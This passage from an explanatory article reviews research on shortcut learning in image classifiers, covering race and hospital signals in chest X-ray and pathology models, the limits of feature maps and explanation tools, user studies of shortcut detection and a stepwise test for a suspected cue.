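|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, hospital A or marker | (5, 1) | 1 | (0.2, 1) | 3 |
| Healthy, hospital A or marker | (5, −1) | −1 | (0.2, −1) | 1 |
| Ill, hospital B or no marker | (−5, 1) | 1 | (−0.2, 1) | −1 |
| Healthy, hospital B or no marker | (−5, −1) | −1 | (−0.2, −1) | −3 |

In case one, the hospital accounts for about 96 per cent (25/26) of the variance. The map shows two groups 10 units apart, one for each hospital, while ill and healthy patients at the same hospital are only 2 units apart. Yet the model's answers are all correct, and changing the hospital does not affect any score.

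In case two, the disease accounts for 96 per cent of the variance, and the map looks like a success because it separates ill patients from healthy ones. But the marker adds or subtracts 2 points and the disease only 1, so the marker determines the sign of every score. The classifier therefore misclassifies every healthy patient with a marker and every ill patient without one.

The map shows only the variance of each entry, while the score also depends on the weight. If the entries are uncorrelated,

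contribution of an entry to the variance of the score = weight² × variance of the entry

In case two this gives 100 × 0.04 = 4 for the marker and 1 for the disease. Neuhaus and colleagues multiply each entry by its weight before running PCA, so their method would reveal the marker in case two and drop the hospital in case one.

Fruit classifiers A and B had the same map but gave different answers. A network's map can also change without affecting its answers. If the network in case two coded the marker as ±2 and gave it a weight of 1, all four scores would stay the same, but the marker would account for 80 per cent of the variance and the map would split by marker.

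A careful user might notice the gap of 0.4 between X-rays with and without the marker if feature vectors had only two entries, but real ones have hundreds. If 100 other entries varied as much as the marker does, they would add about 8 to the typical squared distance between two X-rays, while a difference in the marker would add 0.16. So looking up nearest neighbours in the full space wouldn't reveal the marker either. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which makes a case like this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

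### Race and sex in chest X-ray classifiers

Gichoya and colleagues (2022) reported that neural networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists apparently can't do. Gichoya's team also predicted race from the feature vectors of a network trained to detect disease, and concluded that such networks risk using race in their diagnoses. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined whether that conclusion follows.

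They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, on two public collections of X-rays, CheXpert (127,118 images) and MIMIC-CXR (183,207 images). The network represents each X-ray as a vector of 1,024 numbers and detects 14 conditions. They focused on two labels, "no finding" and "pleural effusion", which is fluid around the lungs.

They first repeated the earlier test on four versions of the network, two of which had never been trained on X-rays. The test keeps the feature vectors fixed and trains a new output layer to predict race from them. The table shows the results on CheXpert as AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random member of the group higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing.

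| What the network had learned before | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network can't have learned to look for race in X-rays, yet its features reveal race about as well as those of the disease networks. So the test mainly shows that X-rays contain information about race and that most feature vectors preserve some of it. Glocker and colleagues compare the method to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. A positive result leaves open whether the classifier uses race.

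They then mapped the disease network's features with t-SNE and the first four PCA directions. The maps showed 3,000 patients, 1,000 from each racial group, coloured in turn by disease, sex, race and age. Disease varied along the first PCA direction. Younger patients lay towards the "no finding" side, as expected, since they are ill less often. Race and sex formed no obvious pattern, although a new output layer could predict both from the same vectors.

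For comparison, the researchers trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its feature vectors varied most by sex and second most by disease, while race appeared mainly in the third and fourth directions of variation. A plot of the disease scores still showed no obvious pattern by race or sex, and the network detected disease about as well as before (an AUC of 0.86 for "no finding", compared with 0.87). This is close to case one in a real network, since sex, the most prominent property on the map, made little visible difference to the diagnosis.

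In the original disease network, statistical tests showed that Black patients were distributed differently from both other groups along the second PCA direction, a difference the researchers had not seen on the map. Their scores for pleural effusion differed too. In the network trained on all three tasks, the tests showed differences between men and women in both disease scores. Such differences don't prove that a network uses race or sex, because the groups may also differ in age or in how ill they are.

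To deal with that problem, Glocker and colleagues compared error rates on test sets in which the racial groups were the same size, were similar in age and had equal rates of disease. On the original CheXpert test set, the network wrongly reported "no finding" for 23 per cent of Black patients who did have a finding, compared with 20 per cent of White patients. On the balanced set, the rate was 20 per cent for Black, White and Asian patients. The gap for pleural effusion remained, with the network detecting 72 per cent of effusions in Black patients, 78 per cent in White patients and 80 per cent in Asian patients.

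The researchers found no strong evidence that the disease networks use race, and they warn that reading plots by eye can miss weak links. Their caution is justified, because none of their methods changes only the race-related part of an image or feature vector. For pleural effusion, the lower detection rate might come from a shortcut, from wrong labels, or from the small number of Black patients in the training data.

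*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* draws a stronger conclusion from similar measurements. It reports that networks for X-rays, eye images and skin photographs all encode age, race and sex, and argues that this leads to unequal performance between groups. It measured encoding by training a new output layer on fixed features, so the objection from the ImageNet network applies to that part of its evidence. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* adds a useful check of whether fairness measures change with how strongly a network encodes the attribute.

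### Removing an attribute from the features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, criticise Glocker and colleagues for not testing whether the encoded information drives the predictions. They tried to test this themselves for 24 attributes, including sex, age, race and 20 illnesses from the patients' records. They used 230,697 X-rays from one hospital in Boston and six foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data so that others can build small classifiers on their feature vectors.

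For each attribute, they used a linear regression to predict the feature vectors from the attribute and subtracted the prediction. They then trained a new output layer on what was left and measured how much worse it detected ten findings:

dependence = AUC with the original features − AUC after removing the attribute

| Attribute | How well the features reveal it (AUC) | Average dependence |
|---|---|---|
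| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Across all 24 attributes, how well the features encoded an attribute was only weakly related to how much the classifiers depended on it. The features encoded sex best, but removing it made almost no difference to the classifiers. Removing heart failure, which the features encoded less well, made the most difference. The odds ratio, which measures how strongly an attribute and the finding go together in the data, predicted dependence better. The absolute value of its logarithm explained about half of the variation in dependence.

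Heart failure isn't clearly a spurious cue, though. An enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs are typical signs of it, and both were among the ten findings. The table shows which information helps detect the findings, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide which information is legitimate.

The subtraction also removes only the information a linear formula can capture. A small neural network could still predict sex from the changed vectors with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues therefore removed five of the attributes again with a nonlinear method, which gave the same ranking. Sex and race had the least effect, roughly a fifth that of heart failure.

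A more basic limit is that they trained a new output layer after each removal. In case two, removing the marker and retraining would give a classifier that relies on the disease entry and is always right, so accuracy wouldn't fall even though the old classifier relied on the marker for every answer. A dependence near zero therefore shows that a classifier can do without the attribute, but not that an existing classifier ignores it.

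A performance gap between groups is also poor evidence that a classifier uses the attribute that defines them. The AUC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, many times the effect of removing race. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together didn't narrow the gaps between the sexes or age groups.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan the slices differently, so the images carry traces of the hospital they came from. Pathology foundation models learn from very large numbers of these images, usually without diagnoses attached. The variety might teach them to ignore these traces.

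de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models, along with a smaller network designed to be more robust. They used 2,000 small image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. On t-SNE maps of the features, the patches generally grouped more clearly by centre than by cancer type. For one model, Phikon-v2, the position on the map was enough to identify the centre almost perfectly.

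The researchers confirmed the groups in the full feature space by looking at the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch:

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. De Jong and colleagues write that the score of a model unaffected by the centre would approach infinity, but some neighbours share a centre by chance. Their dataset has 20 equally common combinations of cancer type and centre. If a model sorted the cancer types perfectly and was unaffected by the centre, about a quarter of the neighbours would still come from the same centre, so the highest realistic score on this dataset is about 4.

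They then checked whether the centre affects diagnosis, using a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. When this classifier was wrong, they looked at the neighbours that had the wrongly predicted type. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 per cent of the closest of these neighbours came from the patch's own centre, compared with the one in five expected if the centre didn't matter.

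If patches visibly group by centre, a nearest-neighbour classifier probably uses the centre, because it decides by distance. A classifier with an output layer may not, because its weights can remove the centre's influence. de Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression, which has such weights, was also more often wrong on the patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of the centre. This suggests that the centre affects logistic regression too, but some patches might be hard for any classifier.

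They also worry that high accuracy on cancer types may depend on the centre, since models that encode cancer type well also tend to encode the centre well. Their dataset limits this dependence, because guessing the cancer type from the centre alone would be right for a quarter of the patches, no better than always answering "breast". The centre could still help a classifier rule out cancer types that the centre didn't supply.

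In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals. They trained output layers on features from nine foundation models to tell cancer from normal tissue. Each training set had 30,000 patches, half of them cancer. In the first set, each hospital supplied half of the cancer patches and half of the normal ones. In the next two, one hospital supplied 67 and then 83 per cent of the cancer patches, and the other supplied most of the normal ones. In the last set, all the cancer came from one hospital and all the normal tissue from the other. The test patches were the same each time, with the pairing of hospital and tissue type reversed.

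Accuracy was above 90 per cent with balanced training data, dropped considerably with an 83 per cent split between hospitals, and fell below the 50 per cent expected from guessing when the hospitals were fully separated. Adjusting the colours of all slides to a common standard, the usual remedy for differences in staining, helped, but accuracy stayed below chance when the hospitals were fully separated.

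The last training set is an extreme test, because nothing in it indicates whether the classifier should learn cancer or the hospital. The 83 per cent set is closer to a real study and so more worrying. The results for the balanced set matter just as much, because an output layer could identify the hospital almost perfectly from these features, yet the cancer classifier hardly used that information. All four classifiers for a given model used the same feature vectors, so the same map would fit both the classifier that was right more than 90 per cent of the time and the one that did worse than guessing. Retraining only the last layer, as Le and colleagues did for skin photographs, works for the same reason.

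### Why the X-ray and pathology results differ

The chest X-ray studies found race and sex in the features but little sign that the classifiers relied on them, while the pathology classifiers could fail badly because of the hospital. Much of the difference probably comes from the training data. In CheXpert, pleural effusion appeared in 41 per cent of White patients' X-rays and 33 per cent of Black patients', so race only weakly predicts the diagnosis. Kömen and colleagues controlled how well the hospital predicted the label, and the problem largely disappeared when they made the hospital uninformative. Kim and colleagues' finding that dependence follows the odds ratio fits this explanation.

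The feature vectors also came from different kinds of training. Glocker and colleagues trained their network on disease labels, which encourages the vectors to separate by disease. Training a pathology model without diagnoses does not favour tumour features over stain features in the same way. Kömen and colleagues found hospital information in many of the directions along which the features vary most. For two of the models, ten PCA directions were enough to identify the hospital about as well as the full vectors did.

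A prominent group may therefore make a shortcut more likely. Kömen and colleagues cite Hermann and others, who observed that networks rely more on easily available properties, even when these predict the label less well. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also supports this. It measured the robustness of 20 models from their features alone, and the measure closely tracked shortcut learning in the classifiers built on them.

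But the relationship isn't strict. In Kömen and colleagues' study, newer models such as Virchow and UNI encoded the hospital more strongly than an early model called Ciga, yet they held up slightly better on the moderately unbalanced training sets. Measuring the feature space can help in choosing between foundation models, but judging a finished classifier also requires knowing what data its output layer learned from. According to *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026), many pathology studies still test their models on slides from a single institution, so a hospital shortcut is likely to go unnoticed.

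### Easy properties take up more room

Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that the properties that vary most in a network's feature vectors aren't necessarily the most important ones. They trained networks on artificial data for which they knew every relevant property, including pictures of objects with different colours, textures and shapes (experiments inspired by Hermann and Lampinen's 2020 paper, *What shapes feature representations?*). Even when the networks had learned all the properties, some accounted for most of the variance in the feature vectors and others for little.

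In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that properties took up more room in a network's representations if they were simple or common in the data. The most straightforward reason they give is learning order, since networks tend to learn simple properties first and those learned first get more room. When the researchers trained a network on the difficult property beforehand, the gap between the simple and difficult properties shrank.

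It didn't disappear, so learning order isn't the whole explanation. Another possible factor is that a network can represent a complicated property in more ways than a simple one such as overall brightness. Suppose a label depends on whether exactly one of two markers is on a film. One network might have a single unit for "exactly one marker". Another might have one unit for "left marker only" and a second for "right marker only". Both networks contain the answer, but in the second, the films with exactly one marker lie in two different places.

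The cues behind shortcuts, such as a colour cast or a watermark, are often simple, so the bias towards simple properties makes them more likely to form visible groups. This helps people who look for shortcuts, but it can also make a cue look more important than it is, for example if the network learned the colour cast early and later came to rely mainly on the cells. A complicated property that takes up little variance may still matter a great deal to the output, so someone who sees groups by hospital and none by disease can't conclude that the network has failed to learn the disease.

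The experiments used small artificial tasks, but Lampinen and colleagues point to similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data. They also expect the problem to affect other ways of analysing feature vectors. Any method that ranks properties by how much variance they explain will favour the simple ones.

### How the choice of data can create a concept

A group also depends on which images or words someone puts on the map. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from BERT, a language model that computes vectors for words in the context of their sentence.

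People often try to find out what a neuron responds to by collecting the sentences that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. Researchers studying BERT found that these seemingly consistent patterns could be misleading, because a neuron that appeared to stand for one concept in one collection of sentences could appear to stand for something else in another. They report that the effect is general and reproducible in that model.

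The fruit photographs show how this can happen. Suppose a neuron adds up roundness and blueness:

| Photograph | Roundness + blueness |
|---|---|
| Apple on blue tray | 1.9 |
| Pear on blue tray | 1.2 |
| Apple on white tray | 0.9 |
| Pear on white tray | 0.2 |

Suppose a neuron's response depends on both apples and blue trays. Someone whose photographs all show apples will find that the strongest examples have blue trays, and may call it a tray neuron. If the photographs all have blue trays instead, the strongest examples will show apples, and the same neuron may be called an apple neuron. Both people describe their own photographs correctly, but each label omits a feature the neuron depends on.

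Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the narrowness of common text datasets, which cover only a small part of the range of sentences people could write. They also attribute it to the geometry of BERT's latent space, where some directions may represent a concept everywhere, some only in one region, and some only within a particular dataset. They recommend repeating such analyses on several datasets.

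The same advice applies to maps of images. One of Kömen and colleagues' datasets contains only lung tumours of a single type, from five sites. They chose it to keep biological differences small, which makes sense for detecting hospital signatures. But with so little biology to separate the patches, a map of them could split by site even if site were a minor property overall. De Jong and colleagues included five cancer types, and the centre still dominated in most of their models, which is stronger evidence.

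A second dataset can also help test a suspected shortcut. If a group of X-rays seems to be based on a metal token, one can add X-rays that have the token but come from other hospitals or show other diseases. If these join the group, the token is a plausible explanation. If they end up elsewhere, the group probably depends on something else its members share. This still tests only what the features encode, not whether the model uses it to classify images.

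### The case for looking anyway

The best reply is still de Bodt and colleagues' point that maps help people find things nobody thought to look for. Methods that test whether a model uses an attribute need a list of attributes to test. Kim and colleagues could measure the effect of heart failure because the hospital had recorded it, but their method can't rank an attribute that nobody recorded. Glocker and colleagues coloured their maps by sex, race and age because those attributes had been recorded too. Someone who opens the images in an unexplained group may notice a property that no one had thought to record, as Delzer and Bender did with the black bars on some tissue images.

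The pathology work gives this reply some support. De Jong and colleagues write that their study began with an earlier t-SNE map on which tissue images grouped by medical centre. Researchers already knew about the cue, staining that differs between hospitals, but the map showed that the problem persisted in a new kind of model. This led to the robustness index and to the analysis of which neighbours cause wrong diagnoses.

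Hypotheses drawn from visible groups need a separate test, and the size of a group is a poor guide to which hypothesis to test first. In Kim and colleagues' study, testing the most strongly encoded attribute first would have meant starting with sex, which was one of the least important of the 24 attributes.

The largest limitation is that finding no suspicious group on a map, as in case two, gives little assurance that a classifier is safe to use at another hospital.

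## How well people find shortcuts with these tools

Someone looking at a similarity map can overlook a group, or notice it and misjudge what its members share. To measure how often this happens, researchers can train a classifier to rely on a cue they have chosen, give people a tool without naming the cue, and count how many find it. Controlled studies of similarity maps have mostly used other tasks, such as estimating a classifier's accuracy or searching for a picture. Most evidence on whether people find such cues comes from other kinds of tool.

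### Estimating, sorting and searching

*Does the Layout Really Matter?* (Grossmann, Bernard and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it matters how a map arranges images, using 72 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw maps of 400 images from four classes. A coloured border around each image showed the class a classifier had predicted, and the workers estimated what percentage of the predictions were correct. Some saw tight, well-separated groups, while others saw the images in almost random order.

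The workers gave higher accuracy estimates for better classifiers, but they underestimated the most accurate ones by about 11 percentage points on pictures of clothes and 16 on photographs of animals. The arrangement had no significant effect on their errors or the time they took, but only eight people saw each of the nine arrangements, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Workers whose maps came from the complete feature vectors underestimated accuracy by 1.6 points on average, compared with 6.3 and 7.7 points for maps made from weakened vectors.

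Grossmann and colleagues suspect that people zoomed in on some part of the map and checked the images there. This is a reasonable way to estimate accuracy, but it works less well for finding a shortcut that appears in only ten of the 400 images. If those ten are scattered, someone who checks 40 images will see one on average and probably think nothing of it, whereas they would see all ten if the images formed a separate group on the map and they zoomed in on it. How the images are arranged may therefore matter more for finding shortcuts than it did for estimating accuracy, but the study didn't test this.

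Bertucci, Hamid and colleagues (2022) compared a t-SNE map with DendroMap, a display that needs no dimensionality reduction. DendroMap repeatedly merges the most similar groups of images, using their full feature vectors, until one group is left. It shows the groups as nested rectangles filled with small pictures, and clicking a rectangle reveals its subgroups. The researchers moved the images on the t-SNE map into a regular grid so that they didn't overlap. Twenty students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning used both displays for seven tasks.

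The students were about equally fast with DendroMap and the grid, and all of them found the specific images they had to search for. When they looked for wrongly labelled images, 15 of the 20 made a reasonable choice with DendroMap and 12 with the grid. Most of their results were similar with the two tools, but they rated DendroMap higher on eight of ten questions, including how much it helped them discover new insights, so how much people like a tool is a poor guide to how much they find with it.

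In one task, which resembled looking for a spurious cue, the students estimated how common certain backgrounds or colours were within a class, such as sky behind birds. Ten of them came close to the true proportions with DendroMap, and seven did with the grid. But the researchers had told them which property to look at, and the hard part of finding an unknown shortcut is thinking of the property. The grid was also a weak baseline. On all 12 datasets that the researchers checked, it preserved fewer nearest neighbours than DendroMap, which preserved fewer than the original t-SNE map.

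*From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) presents LAPEX, a more recent tool that lets people change the images as well as look at them. Like the method used to find the zoom shortcut in the lemon photographs, LAPEX uses a variational autoencoder, which can turn any position on the map into an image. A user can pick two positions, move a slider between them, and watch the image and the classifier's prediction change. Sixteen researchers with computer science backgrounds used LAPEX and an ordinary t-SNE map to examine classifiers of handwritten digits and clothes.

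Participants scored 90 per cent with LAPEX and 63 per cent with the t-SNE map when they had to work out how an image would need to change to get a different prediction. Vanbrabant and colleagues caution that the study was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. On two other tasks, explaining where the boundary between two classes lies and ranking pairs of classes by similarity, the scores didn't differ significantly.

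The slider might reveal a cue that changes the classifier's answer, because it resembles an intervention test, but the researchers planted no cue for participants to find, and an autoencoder often changes several properties at once. The generated images also misled people. Participants ranked three regions of the map by how much they trusted the classifier there, and one region contained no real images. With LAPEX, nine of the 16 moved this empty region up in their ranking, mainly because the classifier gave confident answers for the images LAPEX had generated there.

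### Cats on grass and woodpeckers on cacti

In *ESCAPE*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2023) planted five cues by removing selected pictures from the training set of a classifier that tells cats from dogs. Removing the cats on grass, for example, made grass a sign of a dog.

Eleven participants looked for shortcuts with the full ESCAPE tool. It includes a view that places similar images close together, a panel for comparing correctly and wrongly classified images, and a plot of how strongly a concept is associated with each class. Another eleven had only a table of errors and a list of images showing each one's true class, predicted class and the classifier's confidence. All 22 had experience with machine learning or statistics.

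| Planted cue | Found with ESCAPE | Found with table and list |
|---|---|---|
| Cage (cat) | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass (dog) | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Person (dog) | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink object (cat) | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue (dog) | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

Out of a possible 55 finds per group, the ESCAPE group made 22 and the other group made 8. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p-values of about 0.03 for cages and 0.02 for grass, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The p-value for people in the picture is 0.67, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Hardly anyone found the last two cues, which had the weakest links to a class.

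This is good evidence that an interactive tool can help people find cues they don't already know. It's weaker evidence for similarity maps, because ESCAPE has many other parts. Still, participants used the map-like view and the comparison panel most often when forming hypotheses. They also had two advantages. They knew what kind of fault to expect, because the researchers had asked them to look for links between concepts and classes, and they could start from the classifier's visible mistakes, such as calling a cat on grass a dog.

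The two groups also explored 26 other concepts, including triangular ears, tongues and animals facing the camera. The results don't show how many of these affected the classifier. This matters because a tool is much less useful if it also leads people to many cues that the classifier doesn't use.

A study at Delft University of Technology, *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022), included the case of a shortcut that causes no mistakes. It asked 18 machine learning practitioners to examine a classifier of ten bird species for an hour each. They had no similarity map, but they could use attribution maps, a table of errors, and lists of the features that the classifier seemed to rely on, which the researchers had compiled from crowd workers' descriptions of the attribution maps.

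In the training photographs, every Gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus and hooded mergansers appeared with water. Some woodpeckers in the test set had no cactus, and the classifier got these wrong. The mergansers in the test set also had water around them, so relying on the water still led the classifier to the right answers.

Two thirds of the practitioners identified bugs successfully, and they proposed a suitable correction for 3.5 bugs on average. But they didn't think to look for faults behind correct answers until the researchers prompted them. The table of errors drew their attention to the mistakes, and some found a bad reason behind a correct answer only by accident, while investigating a mistake. The lists of features helped five participants spot such faults, because a word such as "water" or "branch" looks odd in a list of reasons for recognising a bird, whether or not the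 answers are right.

The average probably overstates how well people find bugs with these tools. After people explored on their own, the researchers discussed four particular failures with each of them, so the count includes bugs that people identified after a prompt. The published plots also leave out three experienced practitioners who found fewer than two bugs and didn't want to examine the classifier's features. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many bugs people would have found by just looking through the photographs.

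Some participants reached wrong conclusions. One decided after a few images that the classifier was biased towards colour for most species, then looked at more images to confirm this without checking which colours and species were involved. Others assumed that whatever an attribution map highlighted on a correctly classified image was a sensible feature. This assumption is unsafe because a classifier can label an image correctly by using a spurious feature, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs.

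### When the user doesn't know the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested directly whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't know about. They didn't test similarity maps. They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces attribution maps. The researchers used four methods.
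- Concept activation estimates how much a class score depends on a concept that the user has chosen, such as a hospital tag.
- Training-point ranking estimates which training images had the most influence on the result for a given test image.

They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. To create a shortcut, they added a cue to one class of training images, for example by pasting a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. The other two cues were a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They then used an intervention test to confirm that the classifier had learned the shortcut. It starts from images without the cue that the classifier assigns to some other class:

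spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class once the cue is present / all these images

The researchers counted a classifier as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. They therefore knew which classifiers used the cue, not just which training sets contained it.

The researchers evaluated the attribution maps by measuring how similar pairs of maps look. Identical maps score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The table shows the results for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays.

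| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut classifier on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut and normal classifier, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut and normal classifier, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal classifier on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

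The maps highlight the tag if the images contain it (top row), but they highlight it only somewhat less for a classifier that ignores it (bottom row). Guided Backprop highlighted the tag best when the classifier used it, but also gave the most false alarms.

The comparison on untagged images represents a user who doesn't know the cue and has no images that contain it. A high value means the maps would give this user no reason for suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag, and the value for Guided Backprop clearly supports this. The other three values count as weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the shortcut did change those maps. But users usually have no normal version of their classifier to compare it with, so they couldn't tell that the maps had changed.

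Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they could not distinguish shortcut classifiers from normal ones. Training-point ranking brought up more training images with the cue when the test image also contained it, so the user again had to know which image to choose. The blurred background was the hardest cue to detect, and neither the attribution maps nor concept activation found it reliably, even when the researchers knew it was there.

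A similarity map of the untagged images wouldn't reveal the tag either, since it would contain no tagged images. A user who mapped the training images and opened the youngest children's X-rays would see the tag on all of them, but could also see it by browsing that class without a map.

The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told a random subset of them that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

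| Explanation | Not warned: normal | Not warned: shortcut | Warned: normal | Warned: shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and saw concept activation results rejected the shortcut classifier. Without a warning, attribution maps and concept activation lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubts. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided team may well use the classifier anyway.

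*Post hoc Explanations* also cites a large study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that attribution maps helped people no more than seeing the nearest training images did. Similarity maps show neighbours better than they show anything else, so they may do no worse than attribution maps for some purposes. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues. It proposes a score that works for every type of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had to measure similarity differently for each type.

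### Letting an algorithm choose the groups

An algorithm can also search for suspicious groups. Plumb and colleagues' PlaneSpot recovered planted faults well, but automatic clustering rarely worked in Delzer and Bender's tests of SpRAy.

Such tests measure whether the algorithm's groups match the planted ones, not whether a person who sees a group can work out what is wrong with it. Ahn and colleagues object that automatic methods find groups of errors without explaining which pattern caused them. Someone still has to look at the images and form a hypothesis, and the bird study shows that people can get this wrong even with many explanations.

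PlaneSpot ranks groups by their errors, so it would probably put the mergansers on water near the bottom, like the hand-held tench. It's therefore worth opening some groups that the classifier gets right with high confidence, as well as the top-ranked ones.

### Why known shortcuts are easier to see

If we already know the cue, we only need to check each image for it. Otherwise, we have to consider everything the images in a group might share, and small groups often share something by chance.

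Suppose a tool shows five images from a group, and a viewer might notice any of 30 properties, such as grass, a fence or a person. Suppose also that each property appears in half of all images, independently of the others. The chance that all five images show grass is 1 in 32, so someone checking for grass will rarely be misled. But the chance that all five share at least one of the 30 properties is about 61 per cent, so someone with no particular cue in mind will often see a meaningless pattern. With 20 images, that chance falls to about 1 in 35,000, and opening the extra images takes little effort.

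People who already know the shortcut can also adjust a map until it shows what they expect, which probably made SpRAy look better in Delzer and Bender's tests. Knowing the shortcut makes a success easy to recognise too, as with the hand-held fish in the four-person study of *Concept splatters*. If a participant had noticed a new shortcut, the researchers would have needed further tests to rule out a false alarm.

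Published examples also make these tools look more reliable than they are. Suppose 20 teams each investigate ten suspicious groups, and ten of the 200 groups turn out to reflect a shortcut. If the teams publish only those ten, the method will appear to have worked every time, when it worked for one group in 20.

Tool papers often demonstrate their tools with fictional users. Bertucci and colleagues describe three such people who each gain a useful insight from DendroMap, and Ahn and colleagues describe a fictional data scientist who finds one suspicious concept after another. These stories show what the tools can do, but they leave out unsuccessful searches.

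To estimate how often a tool works, we need to know how many groups people opened, how many suspicions they formed and how many of those a later test confirmed. Studies should also include classifiers without a planted shortcut, as Adebayo and colleagues did, to distinguish people who can detect shortcuts from people who suspect every classifier.

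## Testing a suspicion raised by a map

Suppose someone examines an isolated cluster of 50 chest X-rays on a similarity map, sees a metal token in most of them, and suspects that the classifier uses the token to recognise pneumonia. Turning this suspicion into a well-supported claim takes seven steps, each of which rules out a different explanation.

1. Describe the cue in words that another person could apply, such as "a metal token in the upper left corner". No test can count against a description as vague as "these look alike".
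2. Label the cue on images outside the group too, ideally without looking at the map or the predictions. If 45 of the 50 X-rays on the island show a token, but so do 90 per cent of all the others, the token doesn't explain the island. The labels also reveal whether the token goes with pneumonia in the data.
3. Look up nearest neighbours in the full feature space. This rules out a group that exists only on the flat map.
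4. Compare accuracy with and without the cue inside each class. This rules out a cue that is visible on the map but has no connection with the classifier's errors.
5. Add the cue to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, and measure how the class score changes. This rules out other properties that go with the cue, such as the age of a hospital's patients.
6. Make a control edit of the same size, such as a plain grey patch where the token would be. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance there would have had the same effect.
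7. Train a new classifier on data in which the cue no longer goes with the label, and repeat the edits. If the new classifier reacts much less, the correlation in the old training data probably caused the reaction.

In step 4, accuracy has to be compared within each class because a shortcut raises it in one class and lowers it in another. When the tray is blue, for example, fruit classifier B does better on apples and worse on pears. If X-rays with a token were simply sharper, accuracy would be higher for both ill and healthy patients. Finding the shortcut pattern still doesn't prove that the classifier uses the shortcut, because the images being compared also differ in other ways.

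The results of steps 5 and 6 are interpreted together. If pasting a token raises the pneumonia score by 1.5 and pasting a grey patch raises it by 0.2, about 1.3 of the increase comes from the token itself. The score is more informative than the predicted class because an image far from the decision boundary can keep its class even when its score changes a lot. Step 3 mainly saves work, since the edits can confirm a real cue even if the group that drew attention to it was an artifact of the map.

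One way to do step 7 is to delete every image with the cue and retrain from scratch, but Anders and colleagues warn that this also deletes everything useful in those images, which hurts most when data are scarce. Deleting the horse photographs with a copyright tag would remove about a fifth of the horse class. One of their own methods instead adds the cue to images of every class and continues training, so that the cue no longer helps to predict the label.

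### A white square on every automobile

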